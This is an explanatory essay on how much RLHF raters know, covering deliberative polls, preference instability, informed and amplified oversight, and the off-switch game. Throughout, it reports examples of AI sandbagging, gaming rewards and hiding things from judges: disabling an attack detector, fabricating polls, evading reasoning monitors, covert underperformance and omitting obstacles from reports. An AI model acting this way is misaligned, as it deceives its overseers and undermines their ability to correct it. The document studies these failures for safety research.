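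A wrong belief model can also override a value that the rater holds. Suppose the rater who gave +2 to the warm answer about the antidepressant had noticed the missing warning, knew about withdrawal, and thought that an adult who feels well should get a simple answer. A developer who assumes the rater missed the omission will change the score to −1, replacing the rater's judgement with the developer's own idea of what an informed person would think. The risk is greatest when the rater's verdict surprises the developer, because ignorance is then the most tempting explanation.

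Standard RLHF already contains a belief model, so this isn't a reason to avoid belief models altogether. Standard RLHF assumes that raters' beliefs exactly match what happened, which is almost certainly false for an agent with a long hidden record. Realistically, developers must choose between that assumption and another imperfect one. The comparison of true and assumed suspicion above suggests that a rough model is likely to be an improvement when raters' beliefs vary a lot between situations and the developer can at least tell in which situations raters are more suspicious.

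Developers can also gain some certainty by combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view, an option Lang and colleagues mention. In the log example, one full-view rating is enough. If a rater sees the complete record of a hidden failure and values it at −10, the equation for the rater with 20% suspicion has only one solution, in which a success is worth 10. The same rating would show that the belief model in the second row of the table is wrong, since it predicted 36.

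## How do informed value judgements differ from uninformed ones?

A rater who sees everything an AI did can still misjudge an answer, because the quality of advice depends partly on what happens when someone follows it. For example, a rater can read both antidepressant answers in full without knowing how the person will feel in a month.

Information can change the rater's verdict here by changing what the rater expects to happen to the person, or how much the rater cares about the possible outcomes. If only the expectations change, the developer could in principle have corrected the verdict without telling the rater anything, but nobody else could have made the correction if the rater comes to care about different things.

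### Prediction and value

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, write a person's approval of an action as a sum over possible futures. Each future contributes how much the person wants it, multiplied by how much the person thinks the action changes its probability. A slightly simpler version is enough for comparing two answers:

$$\text{rating}(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, v(o)$$

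Here p(o | a) is the probability the rater gives to outcome o if the person follows answer a, and v(o) is the value the rater puts on that outcome.

Suppose a rater considers three outcomes, with values invented for this example. Coming off the drug quickly without withdrawal symptoms is worth 10. Coming off it slowly without them is worth 6, because the side effects last longer. Having withdrawal symptoms is worth −10. The rater thinks answer B leads to a slow reduction without withdrawal symptoms 95% of the time and to withdrawal symptoms 5% of the time, so B's expected value is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. If the rater thinks that stopping suddenly (answer A) also causes withdrawal symptoms only 5% of the time, A's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0, well above B's.

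The table compares this rater, who has the odds wrong, with another who knows the odds but imagines withdrawal as a day or two of feeling slightly off and values it at −1.

| What the rater learns | What changes | A and B before | A and B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a sudden stop causes withdrawal | Probability under A, from 5% to 30% | **9.0** and 5.2 | 4.0 and **5.2** |
| What withdrawal is like | Value of withdrawal, from −1 to −10 | **6.7** and 5.7 | 4.0 and **5.2** |

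Both raters switch from A to B, so a preference dataset would record the same ratings for both. But a developer could have corrected the rater who had the odds wrong by calculating the better option from that rater's values and a pharmacist's probabilities. For the rater who had the odds right, the same calculation would still give A.

Whether a change counts as one in values or in probabilities depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we split withdrawal into mild cases, worth −1, and severe ones, worth −19. The rater who thought withdrawal was trivial had assumed that every case is mild, and then learned that half are severe. The average falls from −1 to −10, so what looked like a change in values is now a change in probabilities. Not every change can be redescribed this way, because a rater might know every symptom and its frequency and still care more about them after helping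 a friend through withdrawal.

Konya and colleagues call the mixing of predictions and values in a single rating *normative-empirical conflation*. They point out that it can also make two raters who want the same thing seem to disagree when only their predictions differ.

### How far do opinions move?

Much of the evidence on informed opinion comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the 1980s. The organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

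*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one of the best-known deliberative polls, America in One Room, which brought 523 Americans to Dallas in 2019. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. Many of the Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and they heard evidence against both beliefs. The Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. If those explanations are right, both groups mostly changed their predictions about the policies' effects.

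These shifts are unusually large and cover two questions, each within one party. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used results on 65 proposals from four American polls, each with 393 to 962 participants. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Control groups matter because before-and-after figures also include any change that would have happened without the event.

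Two polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta had large, randomly assigned control groups. The 2022 poll covered safety and governance in the metaverse, and the 2023 poll covered how AI chatbots should deal with their users. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared the deliberators with the control groups, who answered the same two surveys but were not briefed and did not discuss the issues. For each question, the researchers measured how much the ranking of participants, from most opposed to most in favour, changed between the surveys. We can convert their measure into the share of pairs of people who swapped places, with ties broken at random.

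| | 2022, metaverse | 2023, AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators and controls | 6,342 and 6,101 | 1,529 and 1,094 |
| Countries | 32 | 4 |
| Pairs that swapped places, deliberators | 38% | 34% |
| Pairs that swapped places, controls | 35% | 31% |
| "No opinion" answers, deliberators | 7.3% → 3.3% | 9.2% → 5.9% |
| "No opinion" answers, controls | 9.4% → 7.6% | 8.3% → 8.2% |

Opinions reshuffled only a little more among people who deliberated than among controls who simply answered again, though this difference appeared on over 90% of the questions in both polls. Without a control group, a developer who briefed some raters, asked them again and found that a third of the pairs had swapped places would badly overestimate the effect of the briefing.

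Random reshuffling largely cancels out when developers pool many ratings, so net shifts in opinion matter more for training. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether these shifts depend on the format of a deliberative poll. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed some of the 65 proposals for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls among people who discussed policy, but not among those who talked about travel. Two very different sources of information therefore had similar effects, which suggests that the content matters and not only the setting. However, AI models and the experts who write briefings may share some of the same blind spots. Unlike the polls, the chatbots also did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

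A deliberative poll gives people facts, time to think, and others to talk with, all together. Goyal and colleagues tried to find out which part changes opinions by studying a third event, in which 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model scored 6,232 of their statements. Groups moved towards whichever side their members argued for, and the link was stronger where speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Whether a statement contained anything new made no detectable difference. The study is observational and the scores are crude, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that these shifts come from people learning facts.

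People also change their minds before hearing from anyone else. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants who reflected on an issue with an AI guide shifted their views by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before their group discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group then shifted more during the discussion, by 0.70 points compared with 0.55. Some of the change that seems to come from discussion may come from thinking that people would have done without it, given the chance.

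A better design would survey people after they read and again after they talk. A South Korean poll did this in 2017, when the country was deciding whether to finish two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used that poll to test whether AI agents built from the records of real survey respondents could stand in for the panel. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Developers can't yet rely on simulations to learn what informed raters would say.

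Political scientists also estimate *information effects* without informing anyone. They measure how much people know about politics, compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and predict how everyone would answer if they knew as much as the best informed. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used this method to study six American presidential elections. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. The method assumes that the people compared differ only in knowledge, but those who follow politics closely may also have different values.

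There is less evidence on whether the shifts last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues found that America in One Room participants still differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later. They attribute this to greater political engagement, which isn't the same as keeping a particular opinion. For the Meta polls, Goyal and colleagues had only one survey from before the briefing and one from after the final session. More polls on AI have followed, including Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, with 503 from India and the United States. The Stanford lab's 2026 poll on AI wearables had 319 American participants and a control group that only took the before and after surveys.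 Repeating such surveys six months later would be cheap compared with running the event, and would show developers whether briefed raters stand by their verdicts.

### When there is no settled value to inform

The formula for a rating assumes that the rater already has a value for each outcome. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and far fewer do so when a survey offers an "I don't know" option.

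With *constructed preferences*, the person does care about things that bear on the question, but forms a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of 10% mortality, though the facts are the same. A rater who has never thought about how far a chatbot should defer to an adult might favour answer A after reading about patronising doctors and answer B after reading about relapse.

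Information has a different effect in each situation. If the rater has settled values, facts correct the rater's predictions, and the result is still recognisably the rater's own view. If the rater constructs a preference, the facts also affect which values the rater applies, so whoever selects the facts has more influence over the result, which an interested party could exploit. If the rater has only a non-attitude, there is nothing to correct. The rater may form a view after a briefing, as some deliberators did in the Meta polls when they stopped answering "no opinion", but it would be odd to say that this view was what the rater had really wanted before.

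Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI replies in conversation. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people, who each scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 for benign to 100 for maximum potential harm. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In an appendix that draws on a much wider pool of pairs, the figure for PRISM is 55%.

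In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 57% of the repeats as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, largely by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Differences this large were uncommon. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points and 71% by no more than 15.

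Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer pools the ratings. They measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

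The results in their appendix imply a smaller number. In simulated panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small change in the panel can easily flip the majority.

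The measure of consistency is also questionable. Requests on the same theme in PluriHarms vary widely in how harmful they are, yet raters are scored as less consistent if their ratings within a theme vary. A rater who gives 5 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods is telling the two apart, but this lowers their consistency score. Raters who treat everything on a topic alike score higher, which might be part of the reason the "consistent" raters were harsher.

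None of these raters received new facts between ratings, so we can't tell from the results whether information would have made their judgements more consistent. Education predicted almost none of the inconsistency, but it is a poor measure of what someone knows about a particular drug or reactor. Still, some raters changed their verdicts without new information, as did some people in the Meta polls' control groups.

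In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested more directly whether raters notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They did not report 91% of these 200 swaps. The study extends earlier experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and failed to notice when researchers swapped their choice for the other.

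The raters' written justifications suggest that they did have preferences. About 35% of the justifications drew on the reply the rater had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 21% drew on the swapped reply, 36% were too vague to trace, and the other 9% objected to the swap. So in many cases the rater still had their original reasons and either didn't notice the switch or didn't mention it. The 21% are better evidence of preferences made up on the spot. The replies were short, the raters had no stake in what they were about, and the page never showed the two side by side. Wu also did not vary how much raters knew.

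Wu also trained reward models on a large public dataset after deliberately reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by less than one percentage point. Reversing 30%, all on the closest comparisons, erased nearly all that both models had learned. If raters' preferences are least settled on close calls, as seems likely, unstable judgements would do more damage than we would expect from their number.

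A direct test of whether information helps would ask raters the same questions four times, giving half of them the relevant facts after the second round. Two rounds are needed after that point to measure whether the informed raters have become more consistent from one round to the next. The test would cost little by the standards of RLHF data collection, and it would also separate raters who were wrong about the facts from those who had no view yet.

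### Asking the public for goals and experts for facts

If most of what raters lack is the ability to predict, developers could stop asking them to predict, as Konya and colleagues propose in Chain of Alignment. Members of the public state *objectives*, which are outcomes they want an AI to bring about or avoid and values it should respect along the way. Experts then write *rules* for the AI's behaviour that they expect to achieve those objectives. In the formula for a rating, the public supplies v and the experts supply p.

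They tried this on three kinds of mental health question, from general information to emergencies, with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts:

1. Around 300 members of the public discussed each kind of question and proposed objectives. GPT-4 turned the proposals with the broadest support into a draft.
2. The experts revised the wording in a workshop.
3. Another 300 or so members of the public voted. An objective survived if more than 75% supported it overall and more than 66% did in every demographic group.
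4. The experts produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
5. A language model scored AI answers by how well they followed the rules, giving more weight to rules that the experts thought more helpful.

When the public voted on each set of objectives as a whole, support was between 96% and 98%. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an earlier process that asked people about whole policies, in which the mental health policy had 76% support. When the experts rated 65 AI answers against the objectives, their ratings correlated closely with the automatic scores (r = 0.84).

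Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on predictions. That may be part of the reason, but high support was likely from the start because the draft objectives came only from statements that had already done fairly well with every demographic group. People can also easily agree on goals that conflict. One objective was for users to feel validated and reassured, and another was to stop them from developing a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. Answer A does better on the first and answer B on the second, so almost everyone can support both objectives and still disagree about which answer is better. The public ranked the objectives, but the scoring formula gives each of them equal weight, so the ranking doesn't affect the result.

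The correlation shows only that the automatic scores match experts' opinions of an answer fairly well. Nobody followed up with real users to see whether the answers made them better informed or less distressed.

A deeper objection is that facts and values can't be separated this cleanly. Some of the objectives refer to "harmful stereotypes" or "appropriate positive action", and an expert can't decide whether an answer leads to appropriate action without deciding what is appropriate. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. The experts also reworded the objectives, although the public could reject the new wording. And they chose which rules to write, so they could favour caution or candour according to their own preferences.

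There is some evidence that the separation partly works. Before judging a rule against the objectives, the experts said whether they personally supported it. Their support correlated slightly negatively with how useful the rule later proved for scoring answers (−0.17), while their judgements of whether it would serve the objectives correlated positively (0.23). These correlations are uncertain because there were so few rules, but they suggest that experts give different and perhaps better answers when asked whether a rule will achieve the goal than when asked whether they like it.

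The harder problem is that what people want depends on what they think they would have to give up for it. Most Democrats in Dallas supported a bond for every newborn until they learned the price, and probably still wanted children to have a good start in life. If the organisers had asked only about that goal, they would have found near-universal support and learned little about how much people would give up for it. Similarly, Chain of Alignment would still favour answer A if it combined an expert's probabilities with the values of the rater who thinks of withdrawal as a day or two of feeling off. Konya and colleagues partly guard against this by introducing the public to each kind of question and having them discuss personal experiences and trade-offs before proposing objectives. Experts can make the predictions, but the public still needs to know enough about the outcomes to judge how much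 each one matters.

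## Should raters know everything the AI knows?

Chain of Alignment takes its facts from experts, but sometimes the AI that wrote an answer knows more than any expert about the subject. Suppose an AI reads a web page about withdrawal, then writes the warm answer about the antidepressant and leaves out the warning. A pharmacist would notice the omission, but probably no rater would notice if the page had described a risk that few pharmacists have heard of.

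Informed oversight would require the rater to know about that risk too, along with everything else the AI knew. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training AIs from comparisons of film clips, posed this as an unsolved problem in a 2016 blog post. Taylor et al. (2016) made it one of eight topics in a research agenda, and by 2025 it was part of Google DeepMind's published approach to safety.

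### Why a more intelligent judge can know less

A judge who is more intelligent than an AI can still miss what it does. Christiano's first example was plagiarism. Developers train an AI to make original pictures, and it submits a disguised copy of an obscure painting. The AI knows what it copied, but the judge sees only the picture. Finding the source might mean searching most of the world's art, and intelligence doesn't shorten that search much.

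Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition for avoiding this problem. Call an output y, its true value U(y) and the judge's score B(y). The score should be an efficient estimate of the value from the AI's point of view. Roughly, this means that the AI cannot predict in which direction the judge will be wrong:

$$E[\,B(y) - U(y) \mid \text{what the AI knows}\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

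If raters' scores are right on average given everything the AI knows, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. Suppose an original picture is worth 10 and a copy is worth 0. The judge knows that one picture in five is a copy but can't tell which, so gives every picture 8. These scores are right on average across all the pictures, but the AI knows which ones are copies, and so knows that a copy's score is 8 points too high and an original's is 2 points too low. Because both get the same score, training will favour copying if it is easier.

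Two of Arbital's puzzles show that some of these gaps are easier to close than others. In one, an AI solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and shows the judge part of its grid. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution and so be unable to tell whether the AI's part is correct. The AI can prove it is correct by showing the rest of the grid. In the other, the judge wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. Someone who finds a message can prove it is there, but an honest AI has no short proof that its picture contains none.

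Christiano later gave an example with higher stakes. An AI guards a computer network, and the owner rewards it when no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. A full record might not help the owner, who could watch every bit cross the network without knowing what the bits will do.

The AI can come to understand more than its judge because it learns from a huge number of examples and keeps the patterns it finds in its network. The judge could look through the same examples, but Christiano sees no guarantee that the judge would find everything the AI found.

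### What counts as something the AI knows?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. This could not happen if the overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and were always correct in endorsing that output.

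The word "knew" is broad here. Shah and colleagues define an *intrinsic reason* as a factor behind an output that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world, as when an AI tells a joke about death to someone who hasn't mentioned that they are at a funeral.

An AI can have an intrinsic reason that it is unable to put into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple program that detects the reason in the network's internal activity. Shah and colleagues compare such reasons to a person's unconscious biases. In one example, a model called an argument strong when the user claimed to like it and unconvincing when the user claimed to dislike it. The user's opinion influenced the model's assessment, whether or not the model could have reported this.

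The table applies the distinction to the antidepressant answer, with invented causes.

| Why answer A does harm | Kind of reason | Would a rater who knew everything the AI knew see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI read about withdrawal and left it out because reassuring answers score well | Intrinsic | Yes |
| The AI has a habit, which it cannot describe, of agreeing with what the user seems to want | Intrinsic | Yes, but not from the AI's own explanation |
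| The person takes a second drug and never mentioned it | Extrinsic | No |
| The drug has a side effect that nobody has discovered yet | Extrinsic | No |

Informed oversight does not cover harms the AI did not foresee, because raters would not discover them even by learning everything the AI knew. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs a new compound without expecting its destructive properties. They class such cases as mistakes, which they would reduce by making systems more capable, releasing them in stages and checking actions before they take effect.

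The boundary is not always clear. In the third row, the AI could have asked about other medicines. Its failure to ask may be a habit it learned in training, in which case the harm has both kinds of reason.

The standard also requires less than full information. It concerns whether an AI does harm knowingly, so how much a rater needs to know depends on the AI. A rater could meet the standard for a simple chatbot that knows almost nothing about medicine and still misjudge its medical advice, because judging the advice requires facts the chatbot lacks. For a very capable AI, raters may be unable to meet even this narrower standard.

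### Can raters reject what they do not understand?

In an online exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to Christiano that raters could give an action a low rating if they couldn't see why it was good. The AI would then be limited to what its raters could follow, and they could raise the limit as AI assistance helped them understand more.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An AI that can only do what its raters understand will never take them. With assistance, raters might eventually understand a particular action, but by then the AI would be capable of more sophisticated ones. Christiano wants safe systems to be about as useful as unsafe ones, because otherwise people will have a reason to use the unsafe ones. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics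 that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

Dai then asked why the raters couldn't just check whether an action had good results. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because the AI may know why an action that looked successful was not. It is also unclear what accepting only actions that raters understand would mean, because every action has some consequences they understand and others they don't.

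Dai also suggested that raters could ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. They would miss some bad consequences, but people miss those in their own plans too. Christiano answered that people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, unless they were lucky or searched through a very large number of options. Training can involve that kind of search, which can find an action that looks good to raters only because of something they don't know.

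Dai was not fully convinced, because people often repeat what has worked before without knowing why. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try various defences until one happened to silence the detector, and then use that defence everywhere. Christiano had already accepted that this kind of reasoning carries the same risk, but considered it too important to leave out. So ordinary human decisions don't meet the standard of informed oversight either. The danger is greater in training mainly because an AI can try far more actions than a person.

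How much is lost by rejecting proposals that raters don't understand depends on what those proposals would have done. Suppose a rater cannot follow 40 of an AI's proposals. If 36 of these would each gain 10 points and 4 would each lose 50, rejecting all 40 gives up a net gain of 160. Rejecting them all is better only if each harmful proposal would lose more than 90. But if the rater starts to approve proposals they can't follow, training stops discouraging the harmful ones, which may then become more common. A strict rule of rejecting whatever raters don't understand also rewards the AI for making proposals that raters only think they understand.

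People can sometimes safely accept work without following it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, that came from work with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers still need to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but they don't need to know how the AI found the proof. There is no equivalent check for medical advice.

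Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggests that a judge could deter forbidden behaviour with only a small chance of catching it, if the penalty were large enough. Suppose that copying a picture saves the AI effort worth 4 points, and the judge catches one copy in 1,000. A penalty of more than 4,000 points would make copying a losing choice on average. But false alarms would have to be very rare. With a penalty of 5,000 points, wrongly penalising one original in 5,000 would cancel the deterrent.

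Saunders assumes that developers can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and that the AI correctly understands the new rewards. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI that learns by trial and error, because it might copy hundreds of pictures and learn that copying is rewarded before it receives its first penalty.

### Being informed about one answer

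Amplified oversight uses AI assistance to bring raters closer to informed oversight. Shah and colleagues describe it as a less ambitious aim because it concerns one input and one output at a time. They want feedback on that output to be as good as it would be from a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. The actual rater doesn't have to become this idealised rater, as long as the method leads to the same verdict.

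One example is an AI that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they defeat the purpose of the contract. Experiments have had mixed results on whether such help makes raters more accurate.

The lawyer in this example knows very little of what the first AI knew, and relies on the second AI to know as much as the first and to have a reason to speak up. This suggests that raters may not need to know everything themselves if something else reliably brings them the facts that would change their minds. The design of the process then matters more than the amount of information raters have. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI simply asked to explain its output might give a convincing explanation in bad faith. They favour methods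 such as debate, in which another AI has an incentive to expose the deception.

Christiano has tried to define more generally when a judge knows enough. *Towards formalizing universality* introduces "ascription universality", the property of being better informed than any particular simpler computation. To have this property, a judge must know the facts the AI knows, but need not understand everything about how the AI works. Christiano's simplest example is linear regression, which fits a line to data. The calculation saves people a lot of work, but the resulting line probably contains no knowledge that they lack. It is still unknown whether large teams of people could in principle follow any reasoning that works. If some reasoning is beyond human understanding, AI assistance cannot make raters fully informed about it.

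Even if raters judged every single output perfectly, an AI could still earn good ratings throughout training while learning a goal that its developers did not intend, then pursue that goal when its situation changes. Shah and colleagues intend amplified oversight to fix flawed rewards, and they propose other methods for this problem, such as training on a wider range of situations.

Harm can also build up over a long task even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access to the model, then added monitoring of its work from start to finish before restoring limited access.

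### When an AI has reason to bypass a person

The off-switch game, introduced in 2017, is a simple mathematical model of an AI that a person can turn off. The AI wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never does better by bypassing them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies what happens when a person and an AI each know something the other does not. In its main example, a person asks an AI to write code that deletes some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows the value of running it in each case.

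| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the AI waits only when it has the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can lose at most 1. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that wants exactly what the person wants can have a reason to act without asking.

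If the person knew both the version and the type of code, they could approve exactly the two combinations that gain something. The average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI has no relevant information that the person lacks, the AI always waits in at least one of the best ways to play. The person doesn't need to know everything about the world. The result also holds if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed.

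Moving only part of the way towards full information can have the opposite effect. In another version of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0. Running type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and running type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. The last row of this table is calculated from these payoffs.

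| What the person knows | Best average payoff | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the version | 1.00 | Always waits |
| Full version number | 1.33 | Runs type A without asking and waits with type B |
| Full version number and type of code | 1.67 | Can always wait |

When the person knows the full version number, it is useful for the AI to wait only with type B code. The person can then infer from the AI's waiting that the code is type B, and refuse the one case that would lose 5. Giving the person better information never lowers the best possible payoff, but here it makes the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues show that more information can even lower the payoff if the person doesn't draw such inferences from the AI's behaviour.

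These results assume that the person is rational and shares the AI's payoffs, that asking doesn't lower the payoffs, that the game has a single round, and that both sides know how it works. Garber and colleagues also note that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case even the best strategy may be undesirable. The game is about approving actions beforehand rather than rating them in training, so it applies to raters only indirectly. The reassuring half of the result is more fragile, since we can't assume that a trained AI shares its raters' aims. A gap in knowledge is enough to produce the worrying half, even if the AI is aligned.

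### Are the AI's reasons enough?

A rater who knew everything the AI knew could still judge badly. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it. Shah and colleagues list biases that may also affect ratings, such as favouring answers that match the rater's own opinions. Unlimited reflection would solve the problem of time, but people can think for a long time without noticing a bias, or find better arguments for the biased view. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling such biases and correcting for them, but this carries the same risk as a wrong belief model, that developers will treat a judgement they dislike as an error.

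Raters don't always need to know the AI's reasons either. A pharmacist can give answer A a low rating without knowing why the AI left out the warning. The reasons matter more for predicting what the AI will do next. If it never learned about withdrawal, teaching it the facts may be enough. If it left out the warning because reassuring answers get higher ratings, it will probably leave out other warnings too.

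Shah and colleagues do not define what makes an endorsement correct. In one of their scenarios, an AI plans a city of identical neighbourhoods, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. It believes the residents would agree if they knew better. Informed oversight would expose the false polls, and informing the residents would test the AI's belief about them. But the residents might learn everything and still disagree with one another about the plan. If whatever an informed person endorses is correct by definition, requiring endorsements to be correct adds nothing to requiring them to be informed. Otherwise, the standard of correctness must come from somewhere else. The missing definition matters less for factual questions, such as whether stopping suddenly causes withdrawal, than for how far a chatbot should defer to an adult who wants to stop.

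Raters also can't easily tell whether they know all of the AI's reasons. They could ask the AI to describe the main side effects of its plan, but it might hide some. Shah and colleagues point out that a decision to hide them would appear in the AI's internal processing. Someone would have to read that processing to detect the decision, though, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers could not yet use the processing to test whether an AI's explanation matched its actual reasoning.

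Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives raters and automatic monitors something to read. However, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors of this reasoning when tests instructed them to. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that its monitors mostly missed cases where the model did poor work without saying so. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

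Even an honest AI would struggle to show that its account of what influenced an output was complete, because it would have to show that nothing else did. This is much like showing that a picture contains no hidden message. One overlooked influence would disprove the claim, but there is usually no short proof that none exists. Some influences may be statistical patterns that can't be described briefly in words, so the AI could leave them out without intending to hide anything.

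Developers can still test parts of an account. If an AI says that the user's opinion didn't affect its verdict on an argument, developers can change the stated opinion and ask again. If the verdict consistently changes with the opinion, the account left something out. If it doesn't change, they have ruled out one influence in that case and have to think of others to test.

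## Should raters judge before or after seeing the consequences?

A rater who knew all of the AI's reasons would still have to guess how its advice would turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. A developer could instead wait for the consequences or simulate them, then ask for the rater's judgement.

A group at Princeton wants raters to see simulated consequences before judging, because raters' predictions are easy to influence. A group at Google DeepMind instead wants approval to be based only on predictions, because an AI rewarded for results may learn to produce results that only look good.

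### Why predictions are easy to exploit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define both kinds of feedback mathematically. A conversation with an AI leaves a person in some state of mind, z, which affects what they believe and what they do next. The relevant facts about the world are s, and EU(s, z) is the benefit the person can expect if those are the facts and they act as z leads them to. For a finite list of possible facts, the foresight and hindsight values are

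$$V_{foresight}(z) = \sum_{s} b(s \mid z)\, EU(s, z) \qquad V_{hindsight}(z) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, EU(s, z)$$

Here b(s | z) is the probability the rater assigns to s after the conversation. P(s) is the probability of s under a separate model of the world that the conversation has not influenced.

The rater's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways, so an AI can raise that value either by leading the person to a better decision, which is what developers want, or by making the facts seem more pleasant than they are. Only a better decision raises the hindsight value.

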